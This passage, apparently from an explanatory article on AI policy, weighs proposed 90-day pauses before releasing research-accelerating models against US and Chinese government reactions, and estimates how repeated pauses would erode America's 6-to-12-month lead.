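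American law would not bind developers in China, and neither government welcomed Amodei's call in September to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's response that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a new model would double the speed of research, a single 90-day wait would set the leading companies back about a month and a half, leaving them still ahead. Six such waits would set them back nine months, enough to erase a 6-month lead and most of a 12-month one. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep progressing at the same speed. They might slow down too if they had been learning from American models, or if Congress adopted the tighter controls on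 chip exports that Amodei also wants.
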